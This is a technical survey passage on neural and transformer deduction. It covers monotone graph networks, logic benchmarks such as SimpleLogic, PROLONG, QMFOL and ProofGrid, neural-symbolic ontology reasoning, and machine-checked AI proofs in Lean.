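In training the networks in the right-hand columns of the table, Morris and colleagues set every negative weight to zero after each step. They also tried a milder remedy, setting the smallest weights, positive or negative, to zero until more than a chosen share of the outputs could no longer fall when facts were added. They tested both methods on WordNet data with two kinds of planted rules: hierarchy rules and rules of the form R(x, y) ∧ not S(y, z) → T(x, y), which have a negated condition.

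| Training | Accuracy | Planted hierarchy rules that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary R-GCN | 89.0% | 0% |
| More than 0% of outputs cannot fall | 79.5% | 0% |
| More than 25% cannot fall | 71.1% | 8% |
| More than 50% cannot fall | 69.6% | 30% |
| No negative weights | 66.9% | 52% |

The milder remedy loses a lot of accuracy before it yields many sound rules. In a similar test with more complex rules, the network without negative weights had a recall of 85% but a precision of only 59%. Morris and colleagues explain that the network had learned the rules without their negated conditions.

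### Scoring functions

The networks create a pair node only for individuals who already appear together in some fact, so they cannot derive ancestor(Ann, Cleo) from parent(Ann, Bob) and parent(Bob, Cleo). A common alternative is a scoring function, which takes the final lists of any two individuals and computes a score for each relation. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, August 2025) extended the rule check to networks that use scoring functions.

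The scoring function RESCAL multiplies every number in the first list by every number in the second, weights the products and adds them up. If none of these weights is negative, the score never falls as the lists' values rise, so the check still works. TransE and RotatE depend on the difference between the two lists, so their scores cannot meet this condition. Networks that take maximums still have an equivalent finite program with any monotone scoring function. For networks that take sums, the proof covers RESCAL and similar functions.

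The rules in these programs are seriously limited because the conditions on x and the conditions on y cannot share an individual. Suppose the only facts are parent(Ann, Bob) and parent(Dan, Eve). Bob and Eve have identical surroundings, so the network gives them identical lists. If it derives ancestor(Ann, Bob), it must also derive ancestor(Ann, Eve). In a monotone network, "parents are ancestors" can therefore be sound only if the network makes every parent an ancestor of everyone who has a parent. With DistMult, another scoring function, Bob also becomes an ancestor of Ann, because (Ann, Bob) and (Bob, Ann) get the same score.

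A large number of sound rules can be a bad sign. On NELL, a set of facts gathered from web pages, 970 of the 980 possible rules with one condition were sound for a network with the scoring function NAM. The network accepted every true test fact, but only 52% of the facts it accepted were true.

### Why averages leave almost no sound rules

The original R-GCN averages the values of a node's neighbours, whereas the R-GCNs in the experiments above added them up. In November 2025, Morris and Horrocks studied networks that take averages and have no negative weights. Extra facts can still lower a value in these networks, because new neighbours with low values bring down the average. If Bob's only child is a student, the average is 1, but adding 19 children who are not students lowers it to 0.05.

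Suppose the rule "anyone with a student child is A" is sound for such a network. It must hold even when a person has so many other children that the student contributes almost nothing to the average. Morris and Horrocks prove that "anyone with a child is A" must then be sound too. In the class of rules they study, every sound rule reduces to conditions on x itself and on whether x has any neighbour through a given relation. Among rules that predict links, they conclude that only those of the form R₁(x, y) ∧ R₂(x, y) ∧ … → S(x, y) remain.

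| Data | Accuracy | Average number of sound rules found |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet with symmetry rules | 100% | 0.4 |
| WordNet benchmark | 95.5% | 0 |
| NELL benchmark | 93.4% | 1 |
| WordNet with hierarchy rules | 99.8% | 22.6 |
| Freebase benchmark | 71.8% | 136 |

Morris and Horrocks attribute the lack of sound rules in the first three rows to this restricted form, which excludes symmetry. But their argument does not fully apply to pair nodes. The node for (Bob, Ann) has only one reverse pair, so averaging leaves that pair's value unchanged. A network that copies that value derives R(y, x) from R(x, y) on every set of facts, so symmetry can be sound. The low count in the first row may therefore be a limitation of the check, especially since these networks answered every test question correctly.

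Some of the rules they did find were absurd. On Freebase, an average of 29 had no conditions at all.

Averaging networks can also follow patterns that no Datalog program can express, such as "at least half of x's neighbours are students". Morris and Horrocks can still explain each prediction with a sound rule, but the rule has to describe the surrounding graph and limit the number of neighbours. On the university data, these rules had 25 conditions on average.

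### What non-negative weights cost

The next table shows accuracy before and after researchers removed negative weights from three kinds of network.

| Data | Sums | Maximums with RESCAL | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, hierarchy and negated rules | 89.0% → 66.9% | – | 86.2% → 71.6% |
| WordNet, more complex and negated rules | 83.3% → 62.7% | 78.0% → 73.2% | – |
| WordNet benchmark | 94.0% → 95.2% | 91.5% → 95.8% | 93.7% → 95.5% |
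| NELL benchmark | 60.4% → 91.9% | 58.9% → 70.6% | 75.2% → 93.4% |
| Freebase benchmark | 68.4% → 75.0% | 58.8% → 91.0% | 68.7% → 71.8% |

The benchmark gains probably overstate the benefit, because accuracy depends on a threshold chosen on separate validation data. With RESCAL on NELL, the area under the precision-recall curve, which does not depend on a threshold, fell from 0.91 to 0.54 on the validation data. The researchers suspect that the unrestricted networks had overfitted those data. On WordNet data with only hierarchy or symmetry rules, most scoring-function networks lost about five points or less under the restriction.

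The large losses occur where the planted rules contain "not". In these rules, "not S(y, z)" means that the fact S(y, z) is missing, so adding S(y, z) removes a conclusion. In classical deduction, adding a fact never removes a conclusion, and non-negative weights combined with sums or maximums enforce this basic requirement in a network meant to deduce.

For designers who want negation, *Bridging Max Graph Neural Networks and Datalog with Negation* (Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2024) describes a broader family of networks that take maximums and relates it to Datalog programs with "not". *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Wałęga and Cuenca Grau, June 2026) examines what the ban on negative weights rules out, for networks that answer yes-or-no questions about single nodes in undirected graphs. If a network's "yes" always survives the addition of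 nodes, edges and labels, an equivalent network without negative weights exists. For these networks, the restriction therefore excludes no monotone behaviour, though training may still fail to find the right weights.

They also show that adding one layer that transforms each node's labels separately allows a limited form of negation. The network can then recognise someone who has a neighbour who is not a student, but it still cannot recognise someone who has no student neighbours.

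## Testing whether a transformer deduces

Language models receive premises as ordinary text and have no rules, truth functions or regions built in. They are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keep a vector for each one. In every layer, a mechanism called attention copies information from one position to another. The rule check for monotone graph networks requires that no weights be negative. Transformers do not meet this condition, so researchers have to test them with questions or examine their internal computations.

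### How deep one pass can go

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) argues that a conclusion of depth n needs about n layers if each layer can apply the rules only once. A network with fewer layers cannot answer every such question correctly in a single pass.

For simple chains this estimate is too pessimistic. If each layer applied the ancestor rule that joins two chains, six layers could cover up to 64 links. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that the number of layers needed for reachability grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Horn rules can have several conditions, and logarithmic growth in layers is not enough for them in general unless every problem that computers can solve in polynomial time also has a very fast parallel solution, which most computer scientists doubt. A test of single-condition chains is therefore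 easier to pass than one with conjunctions.

Writing out intermediate steps removes the bound. A language model generates one token at a time and reads each token back as input. Once it has written "Ann is an ancestor of Cleo", it can use that line as a fact, so a chain of 100 links takes 100 short inferences instead of 100 layers. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers that write a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time. These include inference in EL and in Datalog with fixed rules.

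But the network has to write enough steps. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) shows that a one-layer transformer needs a number of written steps proportional to k to follow k links in succession. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) describes a task that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only with written steps.

When formulas contain "or" and "not", the number of steps can become very large. In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) constructed a seven-layer transformer that decides whether a propositional formula has a satisfying assignment. It writes down a guess, derives what follows, and backtracks when it meets a contradiction. For 20 variables, it is guaranteed to finish within about 42 million written steps, although the paper's formula for typical cases gives fewer than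 500. When the researchers trained transformers on written records of such searches, the networks handled formulas from other random generators but not formulas with more variables than they had seen in training.

### SimpleLogic: the right weights exist, but training misses them

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed how far a trained network can be from the one that is possible in theory. They used BERT, a 12-layer transformer that reads a whole text and answers in one pass. Their problems, called SimpleLogic, consist of facts such as "Alice is kind", Horn rules with one to three conditions, and a question about one adjective. The adjectives carry no meaning, and no problem needs a reasoning depth of more than six.

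Zhang and colleagues first set BERT's weights by hand. The first layer parses the text and each later layer applies the rules once, so the model solves every problem up to depth 10. They then trained an ordinary BERT on 560,000 problems generated in two ways. "Rules first" picks random facts and rules and computes what follows. "Labels first" randomly labels each adjective true or false, then picks facts and rules consistent with those labels. Both methods can produce every possible problem.

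| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
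| Both | Labels first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

A correct procedure would score 100% in every row. The networks had instead picked up statistical features, properties of a problem that predict the answer without proving it. The number of rules is one. Suppose Alice is kind, the only other adjectives are "tall" and "happy", and we want to know whether she is happy. Six single-condition rules are possible, such as kind → tall and tall → happy. If we pick some of them at random, "happy" follows this often:

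| Number of rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Happy" follows | 17% | 40% | 65% | 87% | 100% |

If each number of rules is equally common, a program that answers "yes" whenever it counts three or more rules is right 82.5% of the time without processing their content. Problems with more rules tend to have positive answers because an extra premise can add conclusions but never remove one. In the rules-first data, the answer was "true" for half of the problems with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80.

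To find out whether BERT used the number of rules to predict the answer, Zhang and colleagues built a test set in which the two were no longer correlated for problems with up to 80 rules. Accuracy at depth 6 dropped from 95.5% to 88.3%. Training on balanced problems raised depth-6 accuracy on the labels-first test only from 57.3% to 68.1%, so many other features remained. Removing them all by discarding problems is impractical. Among problems with 15 facts, 58 rules and a particular average rule length, the answer is "true" in 99.1% of cases, and balancing just that group would require generating at least 56 times as many problems.

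Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason, which may be too strong for shallow problems. The network trained on rules-first problems answered 99.3% of labels-first problems correctly at depth 2, so it may have learned to apply rules for a couple of rounds and relied on statistics beyond that. The network trained on labels-first problems had not learned even those first rounds.

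Pirozelli, José and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models*, found a similar lack of transfer between data sets. They trained a network similar to BERT on SimpleLogic, froze it, and trained only a new output layer for RuleTaker, another set of rule problems. The network scored 51% on RuleTaker, where guessing gives 50%.

### What researchers found inside trained networks

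If a network follows a proper procedure, its internal vectors should contain traces of it. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) looked for such traces in a six-layer transformer that finds paths in trees. The input lists the links of a 16-node tree in random order, then gives a leaf and the root. The network must write the path from the root to the leaf, and did so correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

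Suppose the path from root 4 to leaf 9 is 4→8→2→5→9. The network has to choose a branch at node 4, so it needs most of the path before it writes anything. The first layer copies each parent's number to its child's position. The second layer looks up 9 and fetches its parent, 5. The third layer fetches 2, the fourth 8 and the fifth 4. Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining, after the method Prolog uses. Since the first layer only prepares the links, six layers can climb five levels.

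If a layer's attention only fetches the node a certain number of levels above the leaf, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by swapping the outputs between such trees, and the network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five links. On longer paths, swapping the outputs of the last two layers made the network give wrong answers with high confidence, so those layers were doing something other than fetching that node.

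For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores the partial paths at positions it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them at the end. When the researchers overwrote these positions with values from a different tree, paths of up to four links were unaffected, but performance clearly dropped on paths of more than five links. As a fallback, the network guesses, tending to pick child nodes that have children of their own. This works because long paths in these trees have few branches.

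Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, compared this "vertical" reasoning through the layers with "horizontal" reasoning through written steps. To test horizontal reasoning, they gave a two-layer transformer five rules such as A → B and asked whether one letter leads to another. The network had to write out the chain before answering. The training set had only 3,072 examples. Only about a fifth of runs succeeded within 250 passes through the data, but the networks from those runs answered correctly almost every time.

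In these networks, the first layer copies letters to neighbouring positions. The second searches the premises for a rule that begins with the current letter and copies the rule's conclusion. Maltoni and Ferrara decoded the internal vectors and measured attention, and on average over 99% of it went to the expected rule. This is strong evidence of what the network reads, but without interventions like Brinkmann and colleagues' swaps, it does not show that the answer depends on what is read.

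The order of the written steps matters too. On the tree task, a two-layer network wrote 54% of root-to-leaf paths correctly. When it wrote the same paths from leaf to root, so that each step needed a single lookup, it got 99.7% right.

Without written steps, the networks learned no procedure. Given only yes-or-no labels for the letter problems, a six-layer network memorised 150,000 training examples and did no better than chance on new ones. A two-layer network succeeded on an earlier version of the data, but it had learned to count letters, because every "no" example contained one more letter than the "yes" examples. Maltoni and Ferrara also found a flaw in the 2024 tree data, where children away from the main path always had higher numbers than their parents. After they removed this pattern, the backward-chaining circuit was still there, but accuracy on a yes-or-no version of the task fell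 from 80–90% to 50–60%.

### PROLONG: proofs with thousands of steps

Current language models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the limits of a single pass no longer apply to them directly. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, tested eight of these models on PROLONG, a benchmark of 1,200 small Prolog programs, each with one provable and one unprovable query. The programs have no recursion or negation, and only one rule for each predicate, so a prover never has to choose between rules. An ordinary Prolog interpreter takes half a second to run the largest program.

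All eight networks did well on shallow problems. Beyond depth 10, most were close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.5 did best, staying accurate until depth 16 and falling to 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with it until depth 12 but was near chance by depth 22.

These questions take more work than their depth suggests. Most rules have several conditions, each of which needs its own proof, although Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe the proofs as simple chains. The median program has about 230 predicates at depth 10 and about 5,600 at depth 22. Proving a query requires one statement for every predicate. If a network has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting each statement wrong, it completes 80% of the proofs at depth 10 and 0.4% at depth 22.

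Most of the networks cannot have written these proofs out. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged fewer than 20,000 output tokens at every depth. At depth 22, that is fewer than four tokens per statement, while a line of the program takes about seven. These networks therefore skipped most of the steps required in theory. Two smaller Qwen networks ran out of their allowance of 82,000 tokens, even at depth 10.

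Many networks increasingly answered "unprovable" as depth grew, so they mainly missed conclusions rather than inventing them. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries. A correct "no" was often luck as well. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable queries at that depth, but only 34 of its explanations named the fact that was actually missing. Another 21 blamed statements that were provable, and the rest were vague or absent. (OpenAI publishes only summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the full reasoning may have been better.)

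Longer proofs also mean longer programs, so the networks could have failed at either logic or reading. To separate the two, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked four open networks questions of different depths about the same programs.

| Depth of the query | Accuracy, program only as long as the proof needs | Accuracy, program of about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 86% |
| 4 | 98% | 77% |
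| 8 | 84% | 75% |
| 10 | 70% | 68% |

Program length and query depth both lower scores. Longer programs lower them by 13 points even at depth 0, where the query is a stated fact or a near miss. Within the longer programs, greater depth lowers them by another 17 points. The text fits easily within the networks' limits, which are at least 256,000 tokens. However, the experiment stops at depth 10 and leaves out GPT-5.5 and Claude, and some of the errors may come from Qwen networks that ran out of tokens.

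The paper does not describe giving the networks access to tools. A network that could run Prolog would only have to pass the program on, so the test would not measure its own ability to deduce. The eight networks date from February to April 2026, so the scores do not show what the stronger networks released since then can do.

### QMFOL: short proofs among distracting rules

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) obtained much better results at similar depths in *QMFOL*. Their 2,880 questions use English sentences about food, animals, universities and mathematics. Each answer is "true", "false" or "unknown", where "unknown" means the premises don't settle the question. A language model translated each problem from logic into English and back, and an automated prover confirmed that the answer had not changed.

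On QMFOL, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 99.0% correctly and GPT-5.4 97.4%, and both remained stable up to depth 20. Depth 20 alone is evidently no obstacle to a strong network. These results are compatible with those on PROLONG, because the median PROLONG program has 1,820 rules, whereas a QMFOL problem at depth 20 has 20 relevant rules and at most 20 irrelevant ones. Extended reasoning partly explains the high QMFOL scores, since GPT-5.4 scored only 60.3% without it and labelled 88% of the false statements "unknown".

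The distracting rules share terms with the proof but don't change any answers. Adding twenty of them lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 76.7% to 50.4%, while adding 600 tokens of unrelated filler, about the same length, lowered it only to 75.7%. Qwen's drop therefore came from the rules' apparent relevance rather than the added length. Gemini lost less than one point and GPT-5.4 less than two.

Some answers changed from wrong to right when the questions included distractors, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that distractors can stimulate deeper thinking. Chance is a simpler explanation. The researchers scored one response per question at settings that make the output partly random, so some answers would have changed even without distractors.

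Wording also affected accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode scored 97% on questions about universities and 78% on questions about mathematics with the same logical structures. One problem gives the premise that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the task is to decide whether it follows that no natural number is a Mersenne number. The network answered yes, on the grounds that Mersenne numbers are by definition one less than a power of two and therefore odd. This argument is sensible, but the expected answer is "unknown" because the premises do not include that definition.

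### Encoders, decoders and strange names

In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, M. Roy and colleagues (2025) generated SimpleLogic-style problems up to depth 11 and made a second test set with random strings such as "a#d}" in place of the adjectives. They expected encoders, which read a text in both directions, to do better than decoders, which read from left to right and underlie most language models. The smaller networks in the table were trained on problems up to depth 7, while GPT-5 and Claude had no special training.

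| Network | Type | Ordinary words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Encoder | 71% | 61% |
| BART | Encoder and decoder | 74% | 55% |
| Flan-T5 | Encoder and decoder | 76% | 54% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Decoder | 73% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Decoder (presumed) | 93% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | Decoder (presumed) | 100% | 100% |

The case for encoders is weak. Qwen beat BERT on ordinary words. On random strings, BERT had higher accuracy, but the two models ranked true statements above false ones equally well. Roy and colleagues trained only one decoder, which also differs from the other models in size and earlier training, so their results cannot isolate the effect of architecture. GPT-5 made no errors but took about 90 seconds per question, compared with a tenth of a second for BART.

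The test's new names also introduce odd punctuation, so Claude's 28-point drop may not show a failure to transfer to new names. Many of the names contain brackets, which the problems also use to mark "and" and "implies". Roy and colleagues also recorded a "no" after five failed attempts to get a readable answer, which may have lowered the score further.

### A test protocol

These experiments suggest changing one thing at a time.

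| What to vary | What to keep the same | How |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Number of facts, rules and conditions | Arrange 15 two-condition rules and 16 facts either as a tree of depth 4 or as a chain of depth 15 |
| Names | Everything else | Replace each name throughout with an invented but pronounceable word |
| Irrelevant premises | The proof | Add rules that share terms with the proof; as a control, add the same length of unrelated text |
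| Sampling method | Depth and size | Generate problems rules first and labels first, and include some that people wrote |

The tree and the chain need the same 15 rule applications, so a difference in accuracy between them comes from depth. Proof size needs a separate test, with larger trees and chains. A network may answer the same question differently on two runs, so testers should first measure how often its answers change when a question is repeated.

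PROLONG pairs each program with one provable and one unprovable query. This design is worth copying because a model cannot predict the answer from the number of rules, or from any other property of the program alone. It could still use properties that involve the query, such as how often the query's names occur. Anyone using the test should first check that a simple classifier given only such counts scores no better than chance.

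Besides precision and recall, testers should report how many answers hit the token limit, what that limit was, and whether the network had tools. For each "no", they can ask the network which premise is missing, add that premise, and use a symbolic reasoner to check whether the conclusion now follows. For each "yes", they can ask for a proof that software can check.

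## A network's score and a symbolic proof compared

Suppose a network gives ancestor(Ann, Cleo) the value 0.93. This could be a degree of truth in a Logic Tensor Network, a probability in DeepProbLog or the success rate of DeepProofLog's search. In none of these cases does the number show which facts and rules support the conclusion. A symbolic prover returns a list of steps:

1. parent(Ann, Bob) is a stated fact.
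2. parent(Bob, Cleo) is a stated fact.
3. ancestor(Ann, Bob) follows from line 1 by parent(x, y) → ancestor(x, y), with x = Ann and y = Bob.
4. ancestor(Ann, Cleo) follows from lines 3 and 2 by ancestor(x, z) ∧ parent(z, y) → ancestor(x, y), with x = Ann, z = Bob and y = Cleo.

To check line 4, a program puts the three names into the rule and compares the result with lines 2, 3 and 4. It can ignore the rest of the knowledge base and doesn't need to search, so checking is quick even if finding the proof took days.

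If Cleo turns out not to be Ann's descendant, at least one of the two facts or two rules must be false, because every step of the proof is valid. An archivist can start by looking up two birth records. With a wrong score of 0.93, the archivist has no such starting point, since the cause could lie anywhere in the training data or the network's parameters.

The check also gives the same result whether the four lines came from a prover, a badly trained network or a lucky guess. How much to trust a score, however, depends on how well the network did on similar questions. Proof systems for real-valued logics combine the two approaches by deriving bounds such as "at least 0.8" step by step.

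### The arithmetic of trust

If a network gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 82% of 20-step chains without a mistake, but only 37% of 100-step chains. If the errors are not independent, the share of faultless 20-step chains could be anywhere from 80%, when no chain contains more than one error, to 99%, when all the errors fall in the same few chains. For 100-step chains, the range is 0% to 99%.

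If a checker tests each step, the network can retry after a mistake. When each attempt has a 99% chance of being valid, the network needs about 101 attempts on average to produce 100 valid steps. But the checker detects only invalid steps, so the network can still write valid steps that don't help prove the conclusion.

Testing the network's final answers gives a weaker guarantee. If a network passes 2,000 random tests, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.15%, because a network with that rate would pass all 2,000 only one time in twenty. An ontology with 100,000 class names has ten billion possible subclass statements, so an error rate of 0.15% would mean 15 million wrong answers. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require about three million tests without an error.

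The bound also applies only to questions drawn the same way as the test questions. For example, BERT's accuracy on deep SimpleLogic problems fell sharply when only the method of generating them changed. For some monotone graph networks, a program can prove that a rule holds on every input, which no number of tests can establish.

### Few neural systems supply proofs

Krdzavac and Engel's *Neurosymbolic Inference, Reasoning and Proving in Propositional Logic* surveys 43 publications on neural systems for propositional logic, which has no variables or quantifiers. It uses "inference" for applying a valid rule such as modus ponens, "reasoning" for an algorithm that also decides which rules to apply and when to stop, and "proving" for showing that a formula is true under every assignment.

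Krdzavac and Engel's taxonomy separates what a system can do from the assurance it gives that its answers are correct. They labelled each system from its publication, without running it, and then computed statistics over the labels. They labelled thirteen systems as only deciding whether a formula is satisfiable, without giving a proof or explanation. One of these, a network from 2020, was right on 84% of problems with 600 variables.

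A "yes" from such a network is easy to confirm if the network also supplies a satisfying assignment. Confirming a "no" requires a proof, and entailment corresponds to a "no" answer. For example, the family knowledge base entails ancestor(Ann, Cleo) because adding "not ancestor(Ann, Cleo)" makes it unsatisfiable.

Only three systems have assurance labels, four in total. NeuRes, a neural prover, has two because it writes proofs of unsatisfiability that another program can check. DeepSAT, which uses a network to guide proof search, has one for proof validation. Rocktäschel and Riedel's neural theorem prover has the only label for soundness, which is wrong by the classical standard because soft unification allows invalid proofs.

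The survey's averages are less useful than its counts. A system's capability level is the position of its label's group in a list of eight, so a system labelled for the range of its proof methods gets 6 and one that only decides satisfiability gets 1. The period with the highest average, 1943–1989, contains one publication with two labels. The average is lowest for 2025, at 0.8, partly because DeepSAT has only an assurance label, so its capability level is 0 even though it constructs proofs.

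### Proofs in a minimal formal language

Language models can write proofs too, but a test in Lean or a similar system also measures how well a network knows a large programming language. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) avoid this in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* by using a proof language small enough to explain in a short prompt. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, has 15 tasks, including writing proofs, checking them and filling gaps in them. They tested 24 networks released from late 2024 onwards.

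In the basic writing task, each network had to prove 400 propositional statements. Arkoudas and Batzoglou checked every proof twice, once with a strict checker and once with a tolerant one that repairs small slips. For one statement, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a correct proof in English but made a mistake in the formal version. In the formal language, "p and q and r" means "p and (q and r)", so taking the left part gives p, but Gemini wrote "p and q". The strict checker rejects the whole proof because of this line. The tolerant checker can repair the slip and continue, but it still rejects any step whose conclusion does not follow.

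| Network | Strict checker | Tolerant checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% |

The shortest correct proofs had a median length of 19 lines. If GPT-5.2's proofs were about that long and its errors were independent from line to line, its strict score of 84% would correspond to getting about 99.1% of lines right. Because the strict checker rejects faulty proofs and the network can try again, errors at this rate are inconvenient but not dangerous.

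These statements were easy to decide, however. Three quarters of them contain at most three different letters, so an eight-row truth table would settle each one. Scores were much lower on a harder writing task, where OpenAI's o3 proved 22% of the statements and o4-mini 6%, and no network solved the most difficult tasks. Stronger networks have appeared since, so these scores don't show the current limit.

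The benchmark also shows why a network's own judgement cannot replace a checker. Networks often used an invalid step in a proof and then rejected the same step when Arkoudas and Batzoglou presented it separately. The networks were good at guessing whether a proof was correct, but did significantly worse when they had to justify the verdict in detail.

### A network proposes and a checker decides

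These results suggest using a network to search for a proof and a symbolic program to check it. Conclusions that pass the check can then be reliable even when the network makes mistakes.

*NeurOWL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies part of this idea to incomplete ontologies. In its example, the ontology states that cats are mammals and that mammals are animals, but lacks the axiom that pet cats are cats. A user asks whether pet cats are animals.

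1. A symbolic reasoner checks whether the ontology entails the statement. If it does, NeurOWL returns a justification, which is a minimal set of axioms that entails it. Here the reasoner finds none.
2. NeurOWL looks for a class that could link the two, first among the subclasses of "animal" and then among the superclasses of "pet cat". Vector similarity shortens the list, and a language model judges the remaining candidates. It accepts "pet cats are cats".
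3. If no candidate passes, NeurOWL searches all classes. If that also fails, the language model judges the original statement directly.

The answer consists of the proposed axiom and the stated axioms that complete the derivation. The proof is valid, but one of its premises is a guess, and an ontology editor can see which premise to examine. The symbolic reasoner guarantees only the part that uses stated axioms, because the language model accepts or rejects the proposed one.

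To test the system, Yang and colleagues removed axioms from three ontologies and asked about statements that only the complete versions entail. They mixed these with statements that even the complete versions do not entail, chosen either at random or to resemble correct ones. No test statement followed from the reduced ontology, so the scores measure the guessing, not the symbolic step. The table gives F1 scores for the version with vectors trained on the ontology. The last column also requires every linking class that NeurOWL returned to be correct.

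| Ontology and kind of link | Yes or no, random wrong statements | Yes or no, similar wrong statements | Correct links too, random wrong statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoodOn, simple classes | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| SNOMED, simple classes | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Gene Ontology, simple classes | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| SNOMED, "has some" classes | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Gene Ontology, "has some" classes | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.16 |

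NeurOWL often gives the right answer with a wrong or only partly correct explanation, especially for "has some" classes, which can number in the millions. In the Gene Ontology cases that required a search through all of these classes, the correct link was among the top 100 candidates at most 21% of the time.

### AI proofs checked in Lean

In mathematics, the checker can also reject unsupported premises. A user of the proof assistant Lean states a theorem, a person or a network writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Lean can also list the axioms on which the proof depends, so the user can see any extra assumptions.

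In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model. About 45% came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is consistent with Lean checking helping to prevent errors, but a single kind of mistake is little evidence. In November, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that mathematicians then checked the proof with con-leche, a separate checker that Breitner had just created.

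Separate checkers are useful because the kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof was invalid and exploited a bug in the kernel. The proof also passed an outdated version of an independent checker, which had a different bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after receiving the bug report.

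According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean now comes with four additional checkers, and users can run them all with one command. Claude, supervised by Breitner, wrote a proof of consistency for one of them, con-leche. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche cannot accept one as long as set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked this proof, but faults in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause errors. A version in another language, Rust, reduces that risk.

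Checking a proof can also require a lot of computing power. Con-leche checks Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds, but Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. The Xena Project post describes an attempt to compile it that ran out of memory. Compilation succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### What a checked proof leaves open

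A checker confirms that a formal statement follows from its premises, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. Suppose a clerk enters family records in the order "child, parent", while the rules expect "parent, child". If Cleo is Ann's grandmother, the records will contain parent(Ann, Bob) and parent(Bob, Cleo). Every step of the four-line proof will be valid, but the conclusion will be that Ann is Cleo's ancestor instead of the reverse.

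The Xena Project gives a similar example from mathematics. By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so the same claim about all natural numbers is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false statement as well-formed, but nobody can prove it. A mistake that made the statement weaker would be more dangerous, because a network could prove the weaker version and readers might mistake it for the original.

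Reading the statement can be a large task in itself. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and the blog's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system could prove it. This is evidence against definitions that leave out a group, since the theorem would then be false and unprovable, but not against definitions that let in too many groups, which would make it easier to prove.

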